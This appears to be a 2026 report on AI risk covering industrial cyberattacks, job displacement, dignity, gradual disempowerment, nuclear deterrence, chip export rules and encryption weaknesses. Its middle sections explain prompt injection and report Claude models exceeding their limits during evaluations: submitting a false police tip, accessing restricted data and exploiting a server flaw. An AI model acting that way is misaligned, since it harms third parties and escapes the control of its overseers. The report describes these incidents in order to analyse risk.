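Zero Energy is mainly evidence about the first stage of the calculation, getting into a company's network. There is less evidence about attacks on industrial equipment. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Real plants differ from the simulation and from each other, so the calculation shouldn't use 0.3 as the chance of reaching a real plant's controllers. But the result suggests that AI could help attackers with industrial equipment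 as well as office computers.

### Attacks on AI systems

A company that installs an AI system gives attackers a new target. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate the system's data, model or surrounding software to produce wrong results or bypass safety measures. One AI-specific risk they cite is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

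The damage depends on what the AI system has permission to do. If a model only drafts maintenance reports, a successful attack might produce a bad report, which an engineer could catch. But an attack on a model that can change a pump's settings could stop the pump before the engineer notices anything wrong. CISA and its partners therefore recommend sending data out of the control network for an AI system to analyse, without giving the system persistent access to the network.

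In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The theft shows how hard it can be to say what part AI played in an attack. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance said the attackers used fake job interviews and one of the company's internal AI tools (The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

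The theft does not clearly belong among attacks carried out with AI. The AI tool Binance described belonged to the company itself, and criminals can stage a fake job interview without AI, so neither detail shows that the attackers used AI of their own.

The case isn't a pure example of an attack on an AI system either, because the attackers wanted the money and the tool was a way to get closer to it. They had spent months preparing and might have found another way in without it. The theft is strong evidence that an attack on computer systems can do enormous financial damage without affecting any machinery, but it is fairly weak evidence that AI made such attacks more likely.

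The harm was also less widespread than the sum might suggest. According to EconoTimes, Binance said 98% of the affected token assets had been replenished by October 31. If so, the company may have absorbed much of a loss that could otherwise have fallen on its customers.

### Failures in ordinary use

Most of the risks that CISA and its partners list don't require an attacker. A model can become less accurate as a plant changes, which engineers call drift. It can raise so many false alarms that operators become distracted and make mistakes. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can produce a plausible but false answer. For this reason, the agencies advise that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

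This advice roughly matches the agencies' description of current practice. Operators typically use predictive models, trained on sensor data to spot unusual readings, at the levels closest to the machinery. They typically use language models in the business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant. A false answer from one of these language models has to pass through a person or another system before it can affect a valve.

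Many failures would be costly but not dangerous. In the agencies' fictional example, an AI system tries to predict breakdowns in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and the risk they list is that the company might replace equipment too early. Failures can do more harm when a system acts on its own predictions, so the agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and having a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation.

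That fallback depends on people who still know how to run the plant by hand. The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills, or miss a problem because the AI missed it. Any calculation that treats the stages separately will overestimate how well operators guard against a faulty model if the model has gradually made them less attentive.

AI developers have also had accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, took unintended actions, some of them on US government agency websites. In some cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or accessed restricted or paid data. In others, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

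Anderson's Fortune article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an accident from July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently never misled a detective. The police were still unhappy that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident, and said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

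The incident needed only a model with live internet access, a loosely defined task, and a real form that accepted what the model wrote. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is much simpler than training a model never to submit the wrong form, but it isn't an option for a product whose purpose is to use the web.

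Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It identified two recurring problems in those incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was sometimes willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A system with these problems could mistake a real network for an exercise and damage it, even if nobody, including the person who set the task, wanted that.

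Much of this evidence comes from the company whose model misbehaved. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check its judgement that the impact was minimal. It agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently investigate the more serious incidents, with access to transcripts and employees.

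### Physical damage in 2026

AI's part in physical harm is easiest to establish when an AI system is driving a vehicle. In most of the 16 Avride crashes, the software appeared to have made a bad move. A human safety monitor, the last safeguard, was in the driver's seat each time and failed to prevent the crash. A list of crashes can't show how often monitors succeed, because it leaves out the times a monitor braked in time.

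AI's part in attacks on industrial equipment is much harder to establish. Attacks shut down the UK power plant and changed water pressure in American towns, but AI has no confirmed role in either case. The activity against Siemens controllers did involve AI-generated scripts, but the agencies described only reconnaissance and preparation.

AI may have made a difference even if investigators found no sign of it. They may never recover the code an attacker used, and AI could also have helped in ways that leave no trace on the victim's computers, such as translating a manual or explaining how a type of controller works.

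The British shutdown also shows that a successful attack can have limited consequences. The country's wider power supply was unaffected, presumably because other plants could make up the difference. An attack on several plants at once might have disrupted it. However, reported cases like this one help little in estimating the probabilities in the staged calculation, because companies seldom publicise attacks that a separated network or a safety device stopped.

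## How does AI harm work, dignity and the balance of power in a society?

Structural harms can occur without an attack or a software failure. When employers give junior work to AI models, for example, some people lose income. People may also lose dignity if they have less privacy or can no longer argue with an official who has turned them down. And if employers and governments come to need most people less, those people may lose bargaining power. The evidence is strongest for harm to work, because economists can count jobs. It is weaker for dignity, which has no agreed unit of measurement, and weakest for power, where the argument is mainly a forecast.

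### Displacement and productivity

Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks. A junior accountant, for example, enters invoices, matches them to payments and phones clients who are late paying. In the task-based model of automation, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop, employers give each task to a person or a machine, depending on which does it more cheaply. A new AI model might be cheaper than a person for entering invoices but not for phoning clients.

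AI can both reduce and increase demand for workers. Machines displace people from some tasks, so a smaller share of income goes to wages. But production also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more or spend the money they save on something else. Employers then need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. AI can also create new tasks for people, such as checking a model's work, which raise the share of income that goes to wages again.

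Suppose an economy has ten tasks and each receives a tenth of all spending. People do six and machines do four, so wages make up 60% of income. If AI then takes over one of the six, labour's share falls to 50%. The total wage bill is labour's share multiplied by output, so output would have to rise by 20%, from 100 to 120, to keep the wage bill at 60.

Dividing the old share by the new one and subtracting 1 gives the extra output for other shares too. The last column shows how long an economy growing at 3% a year would take to produce that much more.

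| Labour's share falls from 60% to | Output must rise by | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9% | 3 |
| 50% | 20% | 6 |
| 40% | 50% | 14 |
| 30% | 100% | 23 |
| 10% | 500% | 61 |

A fall to 50% over six years would therefore leave the wage bill where it started, although workers as a group would miss out on six years of growth. The same fall over two years would cut the wage bill unless growth sped up a great deal.

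The growth a new machine brings depends on how much cheaper it is than the people it replaces. Imagine a firm that spends $60 on staff and $40 on equipment for each report it produces, and sells the report at cost. A model then takes over $10 of that staff work. If the model costs $9 per report, the price can fall by only 1%, but the firm would have to sell 20% more reports to give its staff as much paid work as before. If the model costs $1, the price can fall by 9%, and a 20% rise in sales is much more plausible. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe technologies like the $9 model as "so-so", meaning they are just good enough to replace people but not good enough to make anyone much richer.

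A very capable model may take over the other tasks too, so workers shouldn't necessarily hope for the most capable AI possible. Even if the wage bill stays at 60, experienced staff could earn more while fewer beginners find work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) searched records from ADP, a US payroll company, for early signs that AI was displacing workers. They sorted occupations by exposure, roughly how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and compared employment across age groups since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Employment among young workers in exposed occupations had fallen relative to that of other workers.

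A year later, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the data to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations. That shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

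A shortfall of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are unemployed, because some may be working in other occupations. For example, two occupations might each have 100 young workers. If ten people who would have worked in the exposed occupation work in the other one instead, the totals become 90 and 110. The shortfall is then 18%, even though everyone has a job. Some of the ten may earn less or have wasted a degree, but that is a milder harm than unemployment. This kind of shift between occupations also fits with the lack of economy-wide displacement in the same data.

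The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and much less because of departures. This is one reason structural harm is hard to see. An applicant who gets no reply, unlike a worker who loses a job to a machine, can't tell whether the employer used AI to do the work, chose someone else or cut hiring because business was poor.

The declines occur mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, as the task-based model predicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which a textbook or written procedure can teach. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and mentoring.

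That pattern could leave an industry short of experienced staff in ten years' time, because people usually gain tacit knowledge in junior jobs. A firm that trains beginners bears the cost, but its rivals can hire them away once they are trained. If AI takes over the routine work that used to pay for the training, every firm has a reason to leave training to the others. The payroll data end in June 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, so they can't confirm or rule out such a shortage.

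It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused, though there is evidence against some other explanations. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A review by SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites other researchers who found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and UK.

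But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was widely used. Estimates that allow for overall changes in each firm's hiring are in the same direction but depend more on the choice of method. The team describes its results as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect.

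Other researchers have found little or no effect. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, who compared unemployment among more and less exposed workers just before the first *Canaries* paper came out. Three of their five measures of exposure showed no detectable difference, and the other two showed a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours.

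These findings can be reconciled. If one exposed worker in ten is young, and one in fifty of those young workers becomes unemployed, the unemployment rate for the whole exposed group rises by only 0.2 points. A graduate who gives up on finding an office job and returns to university doesn't count as unemployed. The Danish surveys covered people in work, while the American gap comes mainly from people who weren't hired. Both reassuring studies also predate the 2026 models. A small effect, confined so far to people at the start of their careers, fits all this evidence better than mass displacement or no effect.

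### What dignity means

If a displaced worker receives full compensation, the wage-bill calculation shows no loss, but many people would feel that the worker had still lost something, usually called dignity.

In ethics, dignity is a worth that every person has equally and cannot lose or sell. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person has dignity and no equivalent. He therefore held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. Hiring a cleaner is acceptable under this principle because the cleaner agrees to the work and can leave, but tricking someone into unpaid work is not.

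Human rights law took up the idea after the Second World War. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights describes all human beings as "born free and equal in dignity and rights", and Germany's constitution makes dignity inviolable. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court reasoned that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if it acted to save people on the ground. An analyst who only multiplied probability by severity might well have upheld the law, so taking dignity into account can change a decision.

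The Catholic Church bases dignity on the belief that God made every person in his own image. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", Leo XIV (2026) places AI among the *res novae*, or "new things", of today. The phrase recalls *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of industrial workers. The new letter's first chapter traces the Church's social teaching from Leo XIII onwards.

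That tradition ties dignity closely to work. In 1981, John Paul II argued that work has value first because a person does it, and only then because of what it produces. On this view, compensation for a lost job replaces the pay but not the worker's part in a common effort. A secular critic could answer that pensioners and students have as much dignity as anyone else, and that many jobs are degrading. Automating a job spent looking at violent images all day might do more for dignity than keeping that job.

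### Automated decisions, surveillance and dependence

AI can make it easier for people to treat others as if they had no dignity, though it can't remove that dignity, because people keep it whatever happens to them.

Automated decisions can harm people's dignity when a system judges them by their statistical resemblance to others and nobody has to explain the result. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a scoring system that treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Many parents had to repay large sums and couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

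The repayments harmed parents financially, and having no one to reason with also harmed their dignity. Officials had designed the rules and pursued the debts, so the software alone was not to blame, and officials can be just as arbitrary without it. If a system gave accurate reasons and a person with real authority heard appeals, it might treat claimants with more respect than a hurried clerk does. The objection about dignity is therefore strongest against decisions that nobody can question, whether or not a machine makes them.

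Surveillance can affect people whom no one accuses of anything. Employers could always put cameras in a warehouse, but somebody had to watch the recordings, so most went unwatched. An AI model can review all the footage and score each worker's pace. Workers who know this may stop chatting, skip breaks or avoid a union organiser. They lose some control over how they present themselves to others, even if the employer never uses the scores.

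Dependence on machines is harder to assess, because people often choose it. Someone may start by asking a chatbot to polish a difficult message to a friend, then ask what to write, and later ask whether to keep the friend. Each request saves effort, but it also gives the person less practice at judging for themselves and makes the next request more tempting. A Kantian would worry about a loss of autonomy. But people have long relied on priests, doctors and astrologers, and a good adviser can help someone think. It matters a great deal whether the company behind the chatbot profits from helping users make better decisions or from keeping them talking longer.

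### Is dignity too vague to measure?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics because it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. People on both sides of the debate over assisted dying appeal to dignity, which suggests that the concept does little to resolve disagreements. The same could happen in debates about AI. Supporters of a robot that washes a frail man could say it protects his dignity by sparing him the embarrassment of being washed by a stranger, while opponents could say it harms his dignity by leaving him without human company for another day.

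An official could instead try to measure the parts, such as the share of automated decisions that people can appeal or the hours of monitoring in a working week. But these measure fairness and privacy, which rather supports Macklin. A defender of dignity can reply that the concept explains why employers shouldn't be able to pay workers to give up these protections, as they could if fairness and privacy were ordinary preferences. The German judgment also shows that a court can use the concept to reach a definite result.

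The objection is strong when it comes to sorting risks. Nobody can say whether AI's harm to dignity is more severe than a four-day power cut, or whether it doubled last year. The UN advisory body that listed "human dignity, value or agency" among the things AI might harm needed examples such as surveillance and criminal sentencing to make the entry clear. A risk register (an organisation's working list of risks) would be more useful if it named the practice and the people affected, and used dignity to explain why the practice is wrong.

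### Why states and firms serve people

Work and dignity both affect power, because people who are needed can bargain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the conference version of their paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, that institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on people. People exert explicit control over institutions, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. But states, economies and cultures also need human participation to function, which gives them a further reason to look after people. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence could weaken.

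Applied to a government, the argument is roughly that AI could make it depend less on its citizens. A government today gets much of its money by taxing wages and what people buy with them, so it gains from having healthy, educated citizens. It also needs clerks, police officers and soldiers, who can strike or refuse an order. If AI takes over most paid work, tax revenue would come mostly from the companies that own the AI, and the government would have more reason to keep those companies happy and less reason to pay for schools. If AI also runs the tax office and flies the drones, fewer people could refuse orders. Elections may continue, but voters would have less power to enforce the results.

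Some governments that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since they tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, is a well-known exception. The comparison suggests that a government's need for its people's work is one of several sources of their influence, and that strong institutions may preserve that influence without it.

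Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in one area would speed up losses in another. Companies with more money could shape both laws and public opinion, and changes in opinion could make it seem normal to hand more decisions to AI. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the systems it depends on. This harm would be on the largest possible scale, and it would count as structural because it could happen without any AI system seizing power or any single company behaving badly.

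### All humans, or most of them?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, gives the most detailed reply. It accepts much of the argument but disputes who would lose power. Wages may disappear, but people would still own the machines, so all income would still go to humans if AI systems earn nothing for themselves. Those people would also remain the main paying audience for culture, so they could reject whatever harmed them. The argument then leads to extreme power for a few people rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

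Even if this reply is correct, most people's share of income could fall sharply. Imagine a society of 100 people in which everyone earns the same wage, wages make up 60% of income, and ten people own all the machines. The other 90 receive 54% of all income. If labour's share falls to 10%, they receive 9% and the ten owners receive 91%. All income still goes to humans, which is consistent with the reply. But output would have to reach six times its old level for the 90 to be as well off as before. Even then, the ten owners would have about ten times as much money as the other 90 combined to spend on lobbying and campaigns.

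Taxes could change that result. According to the notes, if AI systems earned an income, humans could tax it at more than 50% and share out the proceeds. The 90 might want to tax the ten owners in the same way, but their ability to do so depends on the government still answering to them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

The reply is more convincing about the people at the top. A few dozen people lead the dominant states and AI companies, few enough to strike a deal, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. They seem unlikely to compete so fiercely that they all end up powerless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes an exception for misaligned AI, which might mislead its owners or serve them badly. With aligned AI, the notes offer a personal guess that the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration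 of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

The notes also present their best case for the opposite view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries. Their systems don't seek power, but they don't fully serve human interests either, and using them is very profitable. People who object use less AI and lose ground to those who use more. Over time, more people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. No small group is in charge, so none can stop the process. The scenario therefore depends on competition staying broad and becomes less likely if power is concentrated.

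A shorter reply, Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), doubts that power would become concentrated. It argues that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against one person. American and Chinese AI systems seem unlikely to collude with each other, and cheap copies of leading models could spread ownership widely. The point about ownership is serious, but the one about collusion is weaker because employers who face the same prices can all stop hiring trainees without colluding.

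Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that moves towards disaster with little resistance, in which feedback loops only make matters worse. In real societies, unions, protest movements and new laws can also counter these harms, and people can act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A bank can collapse because its customers believe it will. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them might strike or vote for restrictions while employers still need them.

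*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until it becomes clearer, since a slow process gives people time to respond. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If people wait until AI can do their jobs, they will understand the problem better but have less power to act. Jedlička's argument is also not entirely reassuring, because he expects that the conflict over AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

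### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's share structure shows how few people can control a leading AI developer. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion in its public offering in November. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the company warned in its October filing that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

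Two special shares, neither of which pays its holder anything, explain why:

- **The founders' share** belongs to a holding company that the seven founders own. On most questions put to shareholders, it has 50.1% of the votes, enough to outvote everyone else combined. If most of the founders can't agree, it follows the split among the public's votes. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.
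- **The trust's share** lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with five seats, elect a majority of the board. It has no expiry date.

Large investors don't get votes in proportion to their money either. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought a further $26 billion of shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. Some of these companies may have influence in other ways, since AI developers depend on their chips and data centres.

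Similar founder control is common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Controlling a company is also very different from controlling a society, because Anthropic still has competitors, customers who can leave and governments that can regulate it.

The arrangement fits the reply to Kulveit and colleagues better than it fits their own forecast, since identifiable people hold the votes. It might even slow the process they fear, because founders and trustees whom shareholders can't remove are freer to turn down a profitable but harmful product. But neither the public nor the investors who paid $93.5 billion can make them do so by voting.

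## How can AI unsettle relations between states without an attack?

No authority can restrain states the way courts and regulators can restrain a company that takes dangerous risks. A government that feels threatened therefore has to protect itself, and the steps it takes can make other governments feel threatened too. AI can start or speed up this cycle before anyone uses it in an attack. The best-known argument of this kind concerns nuclear weapons and is still mostly a forecast, but competition over chips and encryption has already changed what governments do.

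### Second-strike forces

Nuclear deterrence works because a government that could destroy a rival's cities expects to lose its own in return. The rival can retaliate only if its second-strike forces survive a surprise attack. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to locate, so several nuclear powers also put missiles on submarines, which can hide in the ocean for months. One submarine can carry dozens of warheads, so an attacker who missed one submarine could still suffer terrible damage.

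The tracking that Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared would rely on other new technologies as well as AI. Sonar, satellites and drones can record far more than human analysts could review, and a trace too faint to notice in one recording might stand out when a model compares thousands. The same methods could help a rival find command posts. A state that could no longer order its submarines to fire would struggle to retaliate even if the submarines survived.

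Even a defensive government might then strike first. Suppose it rates the damage from being struck first at 100. If its rival's forces are secure, striking first would bring the same 100 in retaliation, so it gains nothing. Now suppose better tracking lets a first strike destroy enough of the rival's weapons to cut the retaliation to 40. A government that cared only about damage would prefer to strike first once it put the chance of a rival attack above 40%, because the expected damage from waiting would then exceed 40 (0.4 × 100). The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear of attack gives the other a reason to act sooner.

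Few leaders would start a nuclear war on such odds. They might take milder steps, such as keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes or letting officers fire them if they lose contact with the capital. Those steps are also risky because they leave less time to recognise a false alarm like the Soviet one in 1983. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that a war that began this way might be fought without any AI systems, even though AI had made it more likely.

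### How many submarines would survive?

Suppose a rival can find each submarine in a fleet of ten with probability p, and destroys every one it finds. If finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the rival destroys all ten with probability p¹⁰, so at least one survives with probability 1 − p¹⁰. The table also shows smaller fleets.

| Chance of finding each submarine | At least one survives, 1 at sea | At least one survives, 4 at sea | At least one survives, 10 at sea |
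|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 34% | 65% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4% | 10% |

A large fleet of missile submarines stays fairly safe until tracking is almost perfect, but a small one becomes vulnerable sooner. Britain, for example, has four and promises to keep at least one at sea, so better tracking would worry it long before it worried the United States.

With ten submarines and p = 0.9, an attacker would face a 65% chance of nuclear retaliation. Even at p = 0.99 the chance is 10%, which should deter almost anyone. But the defender has a 35% or 90% chance of losing its whole fleet in these two cases, and it can't be sure that its rival is cautious. So deterrence could still work on the attacker after the defender has stopped trusting it, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument requires only that the defender be afraid.

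The assumption of independence may be too optimistic. Submarines of the same design make similar noises and may use the same communications system, so one breakthrough could expose them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has made such a breakthrough and can find every submarine. Otherwise, it has a 45% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Each submarine's overall chance of being found is still about a half, but the chance that at least one of ten survives falls from 99.9% to 90%, which makes the risk of losing the whole fleet about a hundred times higher.

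The chances of finding each submarine can also be linked in ways that help the defender. A ship that is following one submarine can't search for another, and the first explosion would warn the crews of any submarines the attacker had missed. An attacker would have to know at the same moment where all ten were.

### Can AI find submarines?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that it remained to be seen how plausible their scenario was. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can also help the side that is hiding, for example by making deception more effective. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubted that AI would soon let one nuclear power disarm another.

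AI models have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't directly raise p, because a model can only analyse what a sensor has recorded. Light and most radio waves don't travel far through seawater, and a modern submarine can be quieter than the ocean around it. To get better recordings, a navy would probably have to put many more sensors in the water, which would take years and might be hard to hide.

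This is a good reason to doubt that AI will make the oceans transparent soon, but governments may believe otherwise. Navies keep their tracking abilities secret, so a defender has to guess at p, and impressive AI results in other fields could easily raise that guess.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan applied the idea to hacking. One of the best ways to learn what a rival's hackers are planning is to break into the rival's networks. If the rival discovers the intruder, it can't easily tell whether the intruder is watching for attacks or preparing one, because both require the same access.

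The US military has said since 2018 that it will "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile hackers at their source. In 2024 US agencies said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had hidden in the networks of American infrastructure companies, in some cases for at least five years, so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. Each government has reason to see the other's intrusions as preparation for an attack, even if it sees its own differently.

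Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that many analysts expect AI to strengthen attackers more than defenders. If so, states would feel more pressure to break into each other's networks first and to escalate quickly in a crisis. The latest models can take over an undefended test network within hours at little cost, so many more governments may soon be able to attempt such intrusions.

Faster intrusions might ease one part of the dilemma, though. Hackers often enter a network long before a crisis because they can't count on breaking in on the day they need to. If AI let them break in within an afternoon, a government would have less reason to keep hackers inside its rival's power companies in peacetime, but it would also have less warning of an attack on its own power companies. AI can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and nobody yet knows which of these effects will be largest.

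### Race pressure over chips and weapons

Race pressure arises when a state takes a risk because it fears that a rival will gain by taking it first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Work thought the US would adopt them only if its adversaries did and the US fell behind "because they're operating at machine speed". If both sides adopt this seemingly restrained policy and each suspects the other of having started in secret, both will build the weapons.

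Economic competition can follow the same pattern. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train AI models. The US had already restricted shipments of those chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have an ultimate parent there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same requirement covers Macau and other places under a US arms embargo.

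In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An American official could reasonably call this defensive, since a rival's army might use the chips. A Chinese official could just as reasonably call it an attempt to hold back China's whole economy, because the same data centre can train a model for weapons or for hospitals.

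The rule could ease the pressure to race or increase it. If it widens the American lead, US developers could spend longer on safety tests. But Chinese developers who have fallen behind may feel they have less time for tests, and their government has a stronger reason to build up its own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, the US will lose the leverage that made the rule possible. The rule is only a few weeks old, so there is little evidence either way.

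It has also drawn in countries outside the rivalry. Morrison Foerster lists new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. US officials justified them by citing the risk that someone would pass the chips on. Qualifying users headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian company may therefore need a licence for a data centre in its own country that an American competitor could build without one.

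Governments can try to slow a race together. They have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and a group of government experts there has worked on possible elements of an international agreement. The US and Russia have resisted legally binding rules.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that such an agreement needs a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the line, technical means of monitoring compliance, and the political means to punish anyone who crosses the line. The experts in Geneva can make progress on the first two. Monitoring will be much harder, because an inspector can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for a person to approve each target.

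One of their examples of successful cooperation is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each could be confident its retaliation would get through. Compliance was easier to check because satellites could photograph the launchers and large radars that the treaty restricted. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the US withdrew.

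### A secret weakness in encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet relies on two methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which are secure only as long as certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. Governments were already moving to "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different mathematical problems, because a large quantum computer could break the older methods.

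In 2026 AI began to find weaknesses in encryption itself. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published a further attack, this one on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser (2026) notes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that this attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems.

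A separate set of findings is still secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these weaknesses to the US government, and said they don't affect the US post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the companies haven't broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

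Neither company has named the methods affected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, told operators of sensitive systems to stop using several common methods. But the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone has broken or weakened them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

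A working attack on common encryption would be a direct threat, because someone could use it to read a bank's messages or forge a software update, with few steps between the attack and the harm. The harm could also come long after the information is collected. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order from June requires US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and to finish the transition by 2035.

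The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this delay, which adds the years that information must stay secret to the years it will take to replace the encryption. If the total exceeds the years until someone can break the old method, some secrets will come out too early. Officials can therefore describe a threat as both urgent and not immediate. For example, a diplomatic message might have to stay secret for 20 years, and the replacement might take four. The total is 24 years, so even an attack that first worked in 2040, 14 years from now, would expose messages that needed to stay secret until some time between 2046 and 2050.

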